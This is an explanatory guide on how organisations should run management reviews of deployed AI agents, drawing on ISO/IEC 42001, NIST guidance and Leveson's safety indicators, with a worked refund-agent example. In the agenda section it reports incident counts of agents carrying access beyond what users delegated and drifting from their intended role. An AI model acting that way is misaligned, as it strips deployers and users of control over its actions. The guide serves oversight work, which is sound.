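# Management review of deployed AI agent designs: what to cover, how to account for other agents, and how often to review

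## What is a management review of a deployed agent's design?

A management review of a deployed AI agent is a planned examination of whether its design is still adequate, carried out by people with authority to change or stop the agent. An organisation approves an agent based on what its managers believe at the time about the work, the customers, the law and the software, and some of those beliefs go out of date. At the review, managers decide whether to let the approval stand. Industrial firms have reviewed factories and suppliers this way for decades, but the method needs some adapting for software that acts by itself.

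### The agent, its design and its deployer

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a model or a fixed sequence of prompts. By "plan" they mean only that the model produces output that people would call planning if a person had produced it. The ordinary software around the model includes a harness, which turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which gives the model its tools, memory and outside services. The harness may also include checkpoints that require human approval.

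The agent design is the chosen model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, limits and human approvals that make up an agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and is responsible for it.

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the request against the returns policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. It may pay up to $200 without human approval. The retailer chose the model, wrote the instructions, connected the payment system and set the $200 limit. Those choices are the agent's design, and they make the retailer the deployer, even though it did not train the model.

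When the retailer's managers approved the agent, nearly all customers typed their own messages. A growing number now use a shopping agent, software that buys, complains and claims refunds on their behalf. A shopping agent is a counterparty agent, meaning that someone else runs it but the refund agent has to deal with it. Reid and colleagues expect these interactions to become common as customers, partners and suppliers deploy their own agents.

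### Where the practice comes from

Management review developed partly in defence procurement. The US Department of Defense's *Military Handbook-Evaluation of Contractor's Quality Program* (1990) repeats a rule that a contractor's management must regularly review the "status and adequacy" of its quality program. The rule very probably goes back to the Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A, Military Specification* (1963), which covered any supplies or services whose contract cited it. A column in Quality Digest traces other familiar practices, such as corrective action and a central quality authority with access to top management, to the same family of military and aerospace standards.

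The Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995) set October 1996 as the specification's end date and already allowed for contractors who used International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. The duty to review continued after the specification ended. It appears in almost its present form in *Management review*, a short International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) text on quality management, under which top management reviews the system at planned intervals and looks for improvements and needed changes.

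### Clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001

Clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, applies this duty to AI. Any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them can adopt the standard (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023), including a retailer with one bought-in agent.

Very little in clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 is particular to AI. Under ISO's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021), all such standards share clause numbers, titles and core text, with blanks for each standard's subject. The Japanese Standards Association's *MSS のための調和させる構造 和文テンプレート* (2026) prints the current common text in English beside a translation. With "AI" in the blank, the text requires top management to review the organisation's AI management system at planned intervals to ensure it remains suitable, adequate and effective. The organisation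 chooses the interval. Two compliance vendors' descriptions of 42001 itself agree with the common text where they overlap with it. ISMS.online covers the intervals and the three criteria, and Cyberday's *9.3.3* covers the results of the review.

Readers often overlook two of the three tests, suitability and adequacy. For example, *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the review as managers meeting periodically to ensure that the system is effective. Effectiveness is the only one of the three terms that ISO/IEC define, as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". The other two take their ordinary meaning. A workable reading is that a system is suitable if it fits the organisation's purpose and circumstances, and adequate if it is enough to meet the requirements that apply.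 A system can pass two of the tests and fail the third. Suppose the retailer pays valid claims as quickly as it planned to, under controls that meet every rule it has accepted. Its system is effective and, on this reading, adequate. It may still be unsuitable if the retailer built the whole process around human claimants and most claimants are now software.

The managers must consider five inputs:

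- the status of actions from earlier reviews;
- changes in the external and internal issues that bear on the system;
- changes in what interested parties need and expect;
- information on performance, including trends in nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) and their correction, in monitoring and measurement results, and in audit results;
- opportunities for continual improvement.

Shopping agents fit awkwardly into this list. ISO/IEC define an interested party as a person or organisation, which covers the customer and the company that runs the shopping agent but not the agent itself. The agent fits better under external issues, where ISO/IEC's examples include legal requirements, regulators' decisions, and trends in new products and services that use AI. Someone at the retailer still has to notice the trend and put it on the agenda.

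The results must include decisions on opportunities for improvement and on any need to change the management system, and the organisation must keep documented evidence of the results. A decision to change nothing presumably counts, as long as the managers actually make and record it.

Clause 9.3 names top management as the reviewer, meaning whoever directs and controls the organisation at the highest level. If the management system covers only part of the organisation, top management means whoever runs that part, so a retailer that limits its system to customer service could have the head of customer service hold the review. According to drafting guidance in ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a 2023 draft that ISO has since withdrawn, where top management must "ensure" something, others may do the work while top management stays responsible. Clause 9.3 is more direct,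 so although staff can prepare the papers, the judgement is harder to delegate.

### From the management system to a single agent

Clause 9.3 is about the organisation's management system, meaning its policies, its objectives and the processes for reaching them, rather than the design of any one agent. The retailer's directors could hold a review that fully satisfies the clause without mentioning the $200 limit. Using the clause to review an agent's design therefore extends the standard, and a certificate of conformity is not evidence that anyone has reviewed the design.

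However, elsewhere in the standard, ISO/IEC deal with AI systems individually or in groups. The organisation works out the risks and opportunities for each, and designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. ISO/IEC's definition of performance also covers the results of using AI systems, as well as the results of the management system. The refund agent's record can therefore properly go to top management as performance information under clause 9.3.

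Much of the procedure carries over unchanged. Managers set the date in advance, start by reviewing the results of their last decisions, consider changes inside and outside the organisation, and record their new decisions.

The reviewers also need a current description of the design, including the model version and permissions, because several teams may be able to change an agent's settings. They need a standard to judge the design by, which is that an adequate design keeps risk within the deployer's stated limits and meets the deployer's legal duties under present conditions. The retailer must therefore have stated some limits, such as how much it will accept losing to wrongly paid refunds in a quarter. ("Adequate" is broader here than "adequacy" in the three tests, because considering present conditions also covers suitability.) Finally, the reviewers need a list of the design assumptions,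 which are the statements that must hold for the approval to remain justified.

The two kinds of review also require different powers. Clause 9.3 calls for decisions about the management system, whereas people reviewing an agent must be able to lower the $200 limit, take away a tool or switch the agent off. A company with dozens of agents cannot bring each one before its directors. It will have to delegate most agent reviews, which is only useful if the managers doing them have the power to stop the agent.

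The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to a review of a single agent in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, now under revision. NIST asks organisations in item Govern 1.5 to plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of "the risk management process and its outcomes", to define who is responsible, and to determine how often the review takes place. The $200 limit is an outcome of the retailer's risk management, so a review under Govern 1.5 should cover it, while a review under clause 9.3 might not.

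A comparison that NIST published between the framework and the final draft of 42001 supports the same conclusion. It pairs Govern 1.5 with clauses 8.2 to 8.4, on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. It lists clause 9.3 in full beside Govern 2.3, under which executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Manage 1.1, which covers the decision on whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its deployment should proceed, is not linked to clause 9.3. A deployer who wants executives to reconsider one agent on a fixed date therefore has to combine these separate items into one meeting.

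### How review differs from monitoring, change control, audit and incident response

A retailer that already monitors, tests, audits and repairs its refund agent may reasonably ask what a management review would add. A review and these other activities differ in who carries them out, what evidence those people use, and what they have the power to decide.

| Activity | Who acts, and when | Evidence | What they can decide |
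|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Operations staff and automatic checks, continuously | Logs, counts, alerts | To raise an alarm, hold a payment or call someone |
| Change control | An approver, when someone proposes a change | The proposed change and its test results | To approve, reject or send back that change |
| Internal audit | Auditors independent of the refund team, on a planned programme | Records, compared with stated criteria | What to report; they have no power over the design |
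| Incident response | On-call staff and the agent's owners, once something has gone wrong | The facts of that event | To contain the harm, suspend the agent and correct the cause |
| Management review | Managers with authority over the agent, on planned dates or when an event defined in advance calls for a review | Findings from the other four, plus changes outside the organisation | To keep, narrow, redesign or retire the design |

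Suppose the retailer's monitoring counts refunds above $200 that went out without approval, and the count has been zero all year. The limit is being enforced, but somebody who can change it needs to decide whether $200 is still the right figure. Monitoring also covers only what the organisation chose to monitor. If nobody asked for a count of claims from shopping agents, there isn't one, and ordering that count is a typical outcome of a review.

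Change control begins with a proposal. For example, the model's supplier offers a new version, an engineer proposes switching to it, the team runs it on several thousand old refund cases, and the approver says yes or no. When shopping agents start appearing in the queue, the retailer has changed nothing, so there is no proposal to approve. Clause 8.1 of the common text printed by JSA goes somewhat further by also requiring an organisation to review the consequences of unintended changes, but someone has to notice the change first.

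An internal auditor might pull a hundred refunds above $200 and check that an employee approved each one. If all hundred pass, the auditor reports that the control works. The rulebook sets the threshold at $200, so the auditor has no grounds to object to it. The auditor's advantage is independence, because the managers who review an agent often chose its design, and the audit report is one of the few documents they see that neither they nor their staff wrote.

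In an example of incident response, the agent pays several hundred customers twice over one weekend. An engineer disconnects the payment tool within the hour without waiting for the directors, and so has more practical power over the agent in the short run than anyone else. Finance recovers the money, and developers find the fault and check whether the retailer's other agents share it. Clause 10.2 of the common text, on nonconformity, sets out much the same steps in much the same order, then requires the organisation to check that the correction worked and, if necessary, change the management system. The clause applies only where someone has failed to meet a requirement. If the refund agent follows every rule and the retailer still loses money on claims it would have wanted to refuse, there may be no nonconformity to correct.

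In a small firm, the same two or three people may do all five jobs, which does little harm as long as they know which one they are doing. It is a serious mistake, though, to treat good results from the first four as proof that the design is adequate. The refund agent could go a year with no problems in monitoring, sound change tests, a good audit and no incidents, while the customers its designers had in mind gradually stopped writing to it themselves and used software to do so instead.

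## How can an unchanged design stop being adequate?

The managers approved the refund agent because they judged that its design would keep losses acceptable given the claims customers were sending and the staff available to check the large ones. Suppliers, customers and busy employees control many of these conditions and can change them without anyone at the retailer editing a file.

Suppose that each quarter the agent settles 10,000 claims of under $200, averaging $60, and wrongly pays 1% of them. That costs $6,000, within the $15,000 the retailer has decided to accept. Then shopping agents make it nearly effortless to file a claim. Claims rise to 15,000 and the share wrongly paid rises to 3%, so the cost is now $27,000. The design is no longer adequate, even though the model, the instructions and the $200 limit are still the ones the managers approved.

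An assumption can also fail harmlessly. If claims had risen to 15,000 while the error rate stayed at 1%, the retailer would have lost $9,000, which is still within its limit. The design would have been adequate even though the managers were wrong about the volume. A failed assumption therefore doesn't prove that a design is inadequate, but it removes a reason for the approval, so someone has to check whether the approval is still justified without it.

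These assumptions are about the agent's operating conditions, which are the models, tools, data, users, workload and human supervision it depends on in use. The evidence is much better for models than for the rest.

### The supplier changes or retires the model

Many deployers rent their model from a supplier. They request it by name, and the supplier decides what runs under that name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how well a test result holds up under this arrangement. Facchini gave language models a startup pitch and a founder's profile, and asked each model whether to invest and how much. In the main comparisons, only the founder's name and university varied, so a consistent difference in funding was a bias. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total.

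Of the four models in the first round, suppliers had retired two by the following year and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini was using. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. An investment fund using that model would have had an out-of-date audit even if it had changed nothing in its own design. Only one model could be compared across rounds, so the study can't show how common such changes are. The preference for elite graduates appeared in every model and every round, so the old audit would still have identified a real bias, but it would have overstated the bias's current size, which a deployer with a stated limit on losses needs to know.

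Facchini distinguishes two ways this can happen. In version drift, the supplier keeps the model but changes how it runs, for instance through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the supplier replaces or removes the model behind the name. Neither change is visible in the reply to a request.

Two smaller studies also suggest that a model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The supplier could openly reassign that name to newer versions. A dated name is supposed to prevent this, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change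 under one. An effect that averaged 1.176 over eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were the same, and inferred an unannounced update. This is a single case, and a fault in the test might also produce exactly zero every time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had already reported large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023.

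Change control misses such changes because there is no proposal to approve, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out for new model releases. The paper proposes suspending the affected agent immediately until it passes a new validation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic tests that block an update if it falls short of the deployer's standards. Both remedies work best when the supplier announces the change and the deployer can decline it, at least temporarily. If the supplier doesn't announce it, the deployer can only repeat its tests on a schedule and look for differences in the results.

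Retirement is harder to miss, yet many developers still deal with it late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the public code site GitHub for changes that moved software off models and services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. The search found 3,933 such changes. After correcting for false matches using a sample that two people read by hand, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the changes after the shutdown date. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live system, and 45% as planned work with no mention of a breakage. The late share was about the same for popular projects as for obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help either. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, the late share was 73% for both the first retirement and later ones.

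Switching models can also leave the rest of the design a poor fit. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial product, puts forced switches at roughly one every 12 months and warns that instructions tuned for the old model may work badly with the new one. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises testing the new model on the old notes before relying on it. Few developers seem to do much testing. Kim found that only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite, and only 11% of the changes added a line of code for one.

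### Tools, data and users

The closest documented case of a changed tool is OpenAI's Assistants API, a service on which developers built agents. OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. Kim estimates that only 13% of moves away from it came after the shutdown, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which were shut down with 60 to 114 days' notice. Kim acknowledges that leaving the API meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may have encouraged developers to plan. Still, the retailer would be sensible to ask how much notice its payment system's operator gives of changes.

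A tool's failure is harder to notice when the software hides it, as happened in about 8% of the genuine changes Kim's readers examined. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its code turned the error into a default answer. The refund agent could fail in a similar way. If the order system changed its format and the connecting code reported every unreadable record as "no such order", the agent would refuse valid claims while its logs looked normal.

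The evidence on changes in data and users is mostly testimony. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three practitioner workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants asked how to detect that a model had gone stale and how to record changes in people's behaviour that result from using a system. They also said that organisations often know too little about who is using a system, which matters because a tool built for office staff carries different risks when children use it. This evidence does not show how often such changes make a design inadequate.

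The refund agent's design can stop being adequate if the retailer starts selling furniture, because none of the team's old test cases involves furniture. The same can happen if customers work out that nobody reads claims under $200 and start splitting a $350 claim in two. Reid and colleagues add that some systems assume a human is on the other side of an interaction, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable.

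Changes like these can stay hidden because the retailer rarely learns the right answer to a claim. For example, a customer who falsely said a kettle arrived broken is unlikely to admit it later. Dolin and colleagues, in a paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed, note that verified answers after deployment are often late, costly or unavailable.

### Workload and human approvers

A growing workload can weaken human approval more easily than any other control. Suppose that each day one employee approves 60 refunds above $200, spending five minutes on each and five hours in total. If the number triples to 180 and nobody else helps, an eight-hour day leaves 2 minutes 40 seconds for each. The employee can let a queue build up or read less carefully. If they read less carefully, every large refund will still have a recorded approval, so the process would still pass an audit.

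Reid and colleagues want organisations to prepare for several failures, including oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. Yampolskiy, cited by Rao and colleagues, also warns that people monitoring live systems may not keep up with their speed and complexity. Neither warning includes a figure for how many approvals a person can handle before quality drops, so a deployer has to measure that with its own staff.

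Older automated systems offer a precedent. Nancy Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) describes the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The safety arrangements assumed that two controllers would be on duty at the Swiss centre handling the aircraft, but at night this had not been true for some time. Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible conflict alert without his knowledge. The airline involved was supposed to train its pilots to follow the onboard collision-avoidance system whenever it conflicted with instructions from the ground, but it had not been doing so. Nobody appears to have been checking whether these safeguards were in place.

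### Leveson's assumption-based leading indicators

The number of controllers on a night shift at that centre would have been easy to check. Leveson proposes writing down assumptions of this kind during design and then continuing to check them. She calls the checks leading indicators, meaning warning signs that an assumption on which safety depends is broken or dangerously weak. Each indicator is specific to one system. Leveson thinks decades of effort on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, have achieved little. She points out that NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle just before it lost *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

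The assumptions come from a hazard analysis. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Next they examine the people and devices that control the system. Any of these can act unsafely by omitting a needed action, taking the wrong action for the situation, acting too early or too late, or continuing an action for too long or stopping it too soon. The analysts work out what could cause such a failure and design a control against it. The assumptions are the conditions that must be true for that control to work.

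Leveson illustrates this with TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which instructs pilots to climb or descend. The system could contribute to a pilot losing control of the aircraft if it gave a distracting instruction during takeoff, so the designers let pilots switch the instructions off and keep only the display of nearby traffic. This works as long as pilots use the switch only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways. A pilot who left the instructions off for the whole flight would lose much of the protection, so someone has to check how pilots use the switch.

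The designers of TCAS II also assumed that traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and would not exceed that over the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure. If traffic became denser than that, engineers would have to redo the calculations, even though the cockpit equipment had not changed.

For each indicator, the organisation records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. It also makes someone responsible for the check and the follow-up. Leveson decides which assumptions to check by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She avoids estimating probabilities because the estimates are often bad. For example, engineers expected the lithium-ion battery problem on Boeing's 787 to occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000.

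Leveson wants organisations to agree written plans in advance for what the responsible person will do when a check fails, because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away. Before the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, staff had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a dangerous chemical cool. They also raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, which removed the chance of an early warning. Because managers face this kind of pressure, Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring instead. If a hazard occurs, even without an accident, she calls for a complete review of the process that was supposed to prevent it.

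### An assumption register for the refund agent

A deployer can keep these records in a register, with one row for each assumption. The retailer wants to avoid both paying invalid claims and refusing valid ones, and the rows below are based on those two mistakes. The figures are invented, and a real retailer would use its own.

| Assumption | Reason it matters | Check | Owner | Action if it fails |
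|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides claims as it did at approval | The approval tests are the evidence for letting it pay up to $200 alone | Run the same 300 old claims weekly and compare the decisions with those at approval | Engineering lead | Send every claim to an employee until managers accept new test results |
| The payment tool reports correctly whether a refund went through | The agent tries again after a reported failure, so a false report means paying twice | Match the agent's log against bank records daily | Finance manager | Disconnect the tool and pay by hand |
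| A person writes nearly every claim | The $200 limit relies on false claims costing the claimant some effort | Each month, read 200 random claims and count those that software appears to have written; fail above 10% | Fraud manager | Lower the limit to $50 and call a review |
| Claims above $200 stay below 90 a day | One approver can read about that many at five minutes each | Count claims and waiting times daily | Customer service manager | Add an approver, and let refunds wait until one starts |
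| The approver notices claims that the retailer should refuse | For large refunds, this is the main protection | Put five invented bad claims in the queue each week; fail if the approver passes more than one | Internal audit | Require a second approver for large refunds |

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the versions they tested in 2023 gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The retailer should therefore run the 300 claims several times on the day of approval to learn how much variation is normal. Otherwise, when it later checks the model, it will either raise false alarms or dismiss a real change as noise.

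The register includes waiting times because of another of Leveson's examples. After the loss of *Columbia*, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to technical requirements. She suggests treating a rise in approval times as a warning, because engineers might start to work around the authority if approvals took too long. A customer service manager with a long queue and angry customers would be tempted to do much the same.

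Writing the actions side by side also shows that they conflict. At 10,000 small claims a quarter, responding to a changed model by sending every claim to an employee would add about 110 claims a day to the approver's existing 60. That would push the workload well past 90 and probably make the approver less attentive, so a single failure would break three of the five assumptions. The retailer has to arrange spare staff in advance or accept that refunds will be late for a while.

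### Assumptions nobody knows they are making

The main weakness of a register is that people can't record an assumption they don't know they are making. The row about people writing claims is easy to add now that shopping agents have arrived, but when the managers first approved the agent, it may not have occurred to anyone that a claimant might not be a person.

A structured search for warning signs helps to some extent. Leveson reports that Dokas and colleagues tried an extension of her hazard analysis at a drinking water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff were already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. We can't tell from these results how many signs the analysts missed, and Leveson doesn't report whether the added signs prevented any harm. She also says that documenting the assumptions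 behind TCAS II took no unreasonable effort, but acknowledges that her experience is anecdotal and not scientific proof.

A better reply is Leveson's observation that engineers can often guard against a hazard without knowing its cause. The retailer could cap the agent's total refunds at $10,000 a day, when the normal total is about $6,700. The cap would limit the daily loss whether the cause was a changed model, a wave of shopping agents or something nobody had imagined. In the example at the start of this section, growth to 15,000 claims a quarter would bring the agent's refunds up to the cap, and someone would have to ask why. Leveson would also have them ask why the register gave no warning. Perhaps nobody did the check, or perhaps the register never listed the assumption, in which case the reason it was left out may reveal other missing assumptions.

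A cap only helps with losses from rapid payouts. If a model change made the agent refuse more valid claims from customers who write poor English, total refunds would fall and the refusals would not trigger the cap. To find a problem like that, the retailer needs an employee to occasionally read a random sample of refused claims, without a list of what to look for.

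## What should the review examine and decide?

At the review, managers consider the findings from the register, the daily cap and the sample of refused claims together, and decide what the agent may do from now on. They need a more specific agenda than the inputs in clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001.

### The agenda

The nine items below are listed in the order the review takes them. Actions agreed earlier come first because if a promised safeguard is missing, the managers are reviewing a different design from the one they have in mind. Whether the retailer still needs the agent comes last because the answer depends on what the agent costs and how it fails.

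| Item | Evidence required | What counts against the design | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions left from the last review | Proof that each action works, such as a blocked test payment | A safeguard is missing or late | Each action's owner |
| 2. Present purpose, permissions and actual use | The approved description, the current settings and recent logs | A permission nobody approved or needs, or work outside the agent's purpose | Engineering lead and customer service manager |
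| 3. Failed assumptions | The register, with the date and result of every check | A failed or skipped check, with nothing else to justify the approval | The owner of each assumption |
| 4. Performance and human overrides | Investigated samples of paid and refused claims, approvers' results, security tests | Losses above the stated limit, much worse results for one group, or approvers who miss bad claims | Internal audit, customer service manager and security lead |
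| 5. Other agents | The share of claims that software writes, and separate results for them | Worse results for those claims, or no means of telling them apart | Fraud manager |
| 6. Incidents | Incidents and near misses, with causes and corrections | A cause that is still present | Whoever led each response |
| 7. Legal changes | New duties, and the part of the design that meets each one | A duty that no part of the design meets | Legal counsel |
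| 8. Small changes since approval | A list of every change, and a test of the present design as a whole | A combined result that breaks a limit | Change approver and engineering lead |
| 9. Whether the agent is still needed | Full cost per settled claim, compared with the alternatives | A simpler alternative does the job as well | Finance manager |

For the second item, the managers need to compare what the agent can do now with what they approved. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a structured inventory for this comparison. It records the agent's tools, credentials and memory, the actions that need approval, and whether investigators could reconstruct an incident from the logs. Software can then compare one version with the next and flag "authority drift", such as a new tool or a missing approval step. Dutta and Moharir made 33 such changes to the inventories of 13 open-source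 agents, and their program identified the type of every change. However, the program only compares written inventories, so it would miss a permission that an engineer granted without recording it. The retailer should therefore take its list directly from the payment and order systems.

A correct list of permissions doesn't show how the agent uses them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of 695 incidents, includes 28 in which an agent carried access or authority from earlier work into activities beyond what the user had delegated. Another category covers 56 incidents in which the agent's behaviour drifted from its intended role or from what the user currently wanted, most often because of what it had retained from earlier exchanges. These are all known failures, so the counts don't measure how common either problem is among agents in general, but they are a good reason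 to read logs. The refund agent, for instance, might start using its access to order histories to answer warranty questions without exceeding its permissions.

The human overrides in item 4 are cases in which an employee rejects or changes what the agent proposed. If the override rate falls, for example because the approver rejected 8% of proposed refunds in spring and 3% in autumn, the agent may have improved, or the approver may have stopped reading the proposals. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) warns that sending people too many low-risk cases can lead them to approve mechanically. It recommends tracking their workload, the waiting time, the share of cases that didn't need a human, and the recurring reasons for escalation. If the approver still catches nearly all the invented bad claims in the register's weekly check, the agent has probably improved.

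Item 8 is on the agenda because sensible change control lets small changes through quickly, so senior managers may never see them. The cloud provider AWS, in *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, advises customers to classify each change by technical scope and business impact, so that rewording an instruction gets less scrutiny than adding a tool. AWS also recommends checking periodically, for example quarterly, whether the agent still fits current business processes, policies and rules, because slow drift otherwise builds up unnoticed. The retailer should go further and test the whole current design, since separate tests of ten changes can't show how the ten work together.

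Item 9 requires an alternative to compare the agent with. In *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) suggest conventional automation or a service that people provide. In their fictional bank example, the cost per resolved request includes failed attempts and corrections, and a request doesn't count as resolved if the customer has to call again about an error. If most of the refund agent's work turned out to be claims for broken kettles under $30, a fixed rule that paid those claims might be cheaper and much easier to test.

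### What counts as good evidence

Cuneo and colleagues want each test requirement to specify the claim, method, pass mark, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. "The agent is 98% accurate" omits nearly all of this. A usable version would be: "Auditors investigated 1,000 randomly chosen claims that the current agent had paid in September and found that 1.8% were invalid, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 2.8%. The pass mark was 2.5%."

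Valid evidence about an agent may not apply to the conditions it now works in. The retailer's old tests on kettles, for instance, are still valid but don't apply to furniture claims. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a scheme based on this distinction. An agent's authority shrinks when the supporting evidence stops applying, even if the agent hasn't changed, and can grow again when new evidence arrives. Shajari tested the scheme only in a simulated trading system and doesn't claim to have shown that it prevents harm.

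On this reasoning, a permission is harder to justify when the evidence it depends on is missing. Managers who applied this strictly would have to suspend many agents, because few deployers are likely to have current evidence for everything their agents do. A more practical rule is to ask how much the retailer could lose before the evidence arrives. It might tolerate an agent's untested power to issue $20 vouchers for a month, but not an untested power to pay $200 refunds.

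Reviewers should also check where a record comes from. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of its execution. The register's daily match against bank records serves this purpose for refunds.

### Why a dashboard of averages is not enough

Suppose the retailer's dashboard shows that the agent decided 97% of 10,000 claims correctly. Customers who write poor English made 500 of the claims, and the agent wrongly refused 150 of them. It made another 150 mistakes on the remaining 9,500. The 97% figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent was wrong 30% of the time for one group and less than 2% of the time for everyone else. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an aggregate accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors. The managers need separate results by type of customer, size of claim and product, and they should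 read a few complete cases themselves.

The average leaves out people who don't use the system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies to monitor for unintended consequences, which typically includes checking whether certain demographics are not using the system. At the retailer, the missing people might be customers who gave up on the refund form before submitting a claim.

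Practitioners in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised two more problems with choosing measures. One was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the retailer rewarded its approver for keeping the queue short, a short queue would no longer be a sign that one person could handle the work. The other was the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easiest to get. The retailer can read the time per refund from its logs, but has to investigate cases by hand to find out whether it refused valid claims. A dashboard will therefore tend to include refund times and omit wrongly refused claims.

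### How the agenda compares with three published lists

In their report, NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operational monitoring, or whether the service is consistent;
- human factors, which covers how people and the system interact;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules;
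- large-scale impacts, meaning wide effects on people and society.

The first four categories supply evidence for item 4 of the agenda, and compliance supplies it for item 7. The agenda has no item for large-scale impacts. A single retailer can hardly measure these, but it can at least examine which customers its agent refuses. Rao and colleagues have no category for unfinished actions, other organisations' agents, the combined effect of small changes or whether anyone still needs the system. They aimed to map the difficulties of monitoring, and they don't prescribe a review or a set of decisions. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A management review makes particular people responsible for acting on the findings.

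Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added criteria for AI agents to its technical standard in June. Agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and their interactions with their environment. This monitoring may cover, for example, drift from goals, actions outside the permitted scope, conflicts between agents, faults in tools and memory, and changes in constraints and authorisations. Because the criteria use the word "may", an agency could probably skip some of these and still comply. Evaluation must include periodic review and re-validation, but the criteria set no frequency.

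The closest Australian equivalent to a management review is in a separate policy, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, which requires agencies to review each high-risk use of AI at least every 12 months. Agencies must report to a governing board or senior executive on whether the use is operating as intended and whether they are managing its risks effectively. They must also recheck their impact assessment after a material change, and should watch for changes by suppliers and lawmakers. Several immaterial changes could add up to a material one without prompting a recheck. Agencies must define their business needs when they design an agent, but the policy doesn't require them to check at the annual review whether those needs remain.

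Cuneo and colleagues call for reassessment when there is a change in behaviour, cost, obligations, data, models, tools, dependencies, scale or authority. This list covers much of the agenda and usefully includes cost, but it omits users and counterparty agents. A wave of shopping agents might therefore trigger a reassessment only after it had raised the number of claims or altered the refund agent's behaviour. The deployer reassesses only what the change affects. When the fictional bank adds a new source of bills, it repeats its security and quality checks but can reuse its evidence on payment approvals. This saves effort, but a deployer could pass several targeted reassessments in a row without anyone examining the combined effect of the changes. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that interacting agents may have effects beyond the scope of one assessment, and that nobody has yet validated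 the method empirically.

### Who decides, and with what authority

The chair should be a manager who answers for the agent's results and has authority over both the team that built it and the team that uses it. At the retailer, that could be the head of operations. The customer service, finance and fraud managers should attend, along with the security lead and legal counsel. An employee who approves large refunds should also attend, because approvers know best how carefully they read the queue at the end of a long day. Internal auditors should present their findings but not take part in the decision, because they may later have to audit it.

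Cuneo and colleagues suggest a similar mix of members, led by the use case owner and a technical architect. AWS warns that agents can drift away from business objectives if only technical staff manage the changes. Neither source tests whether broader membership improves decisions, so the case for it is based on reasoning.

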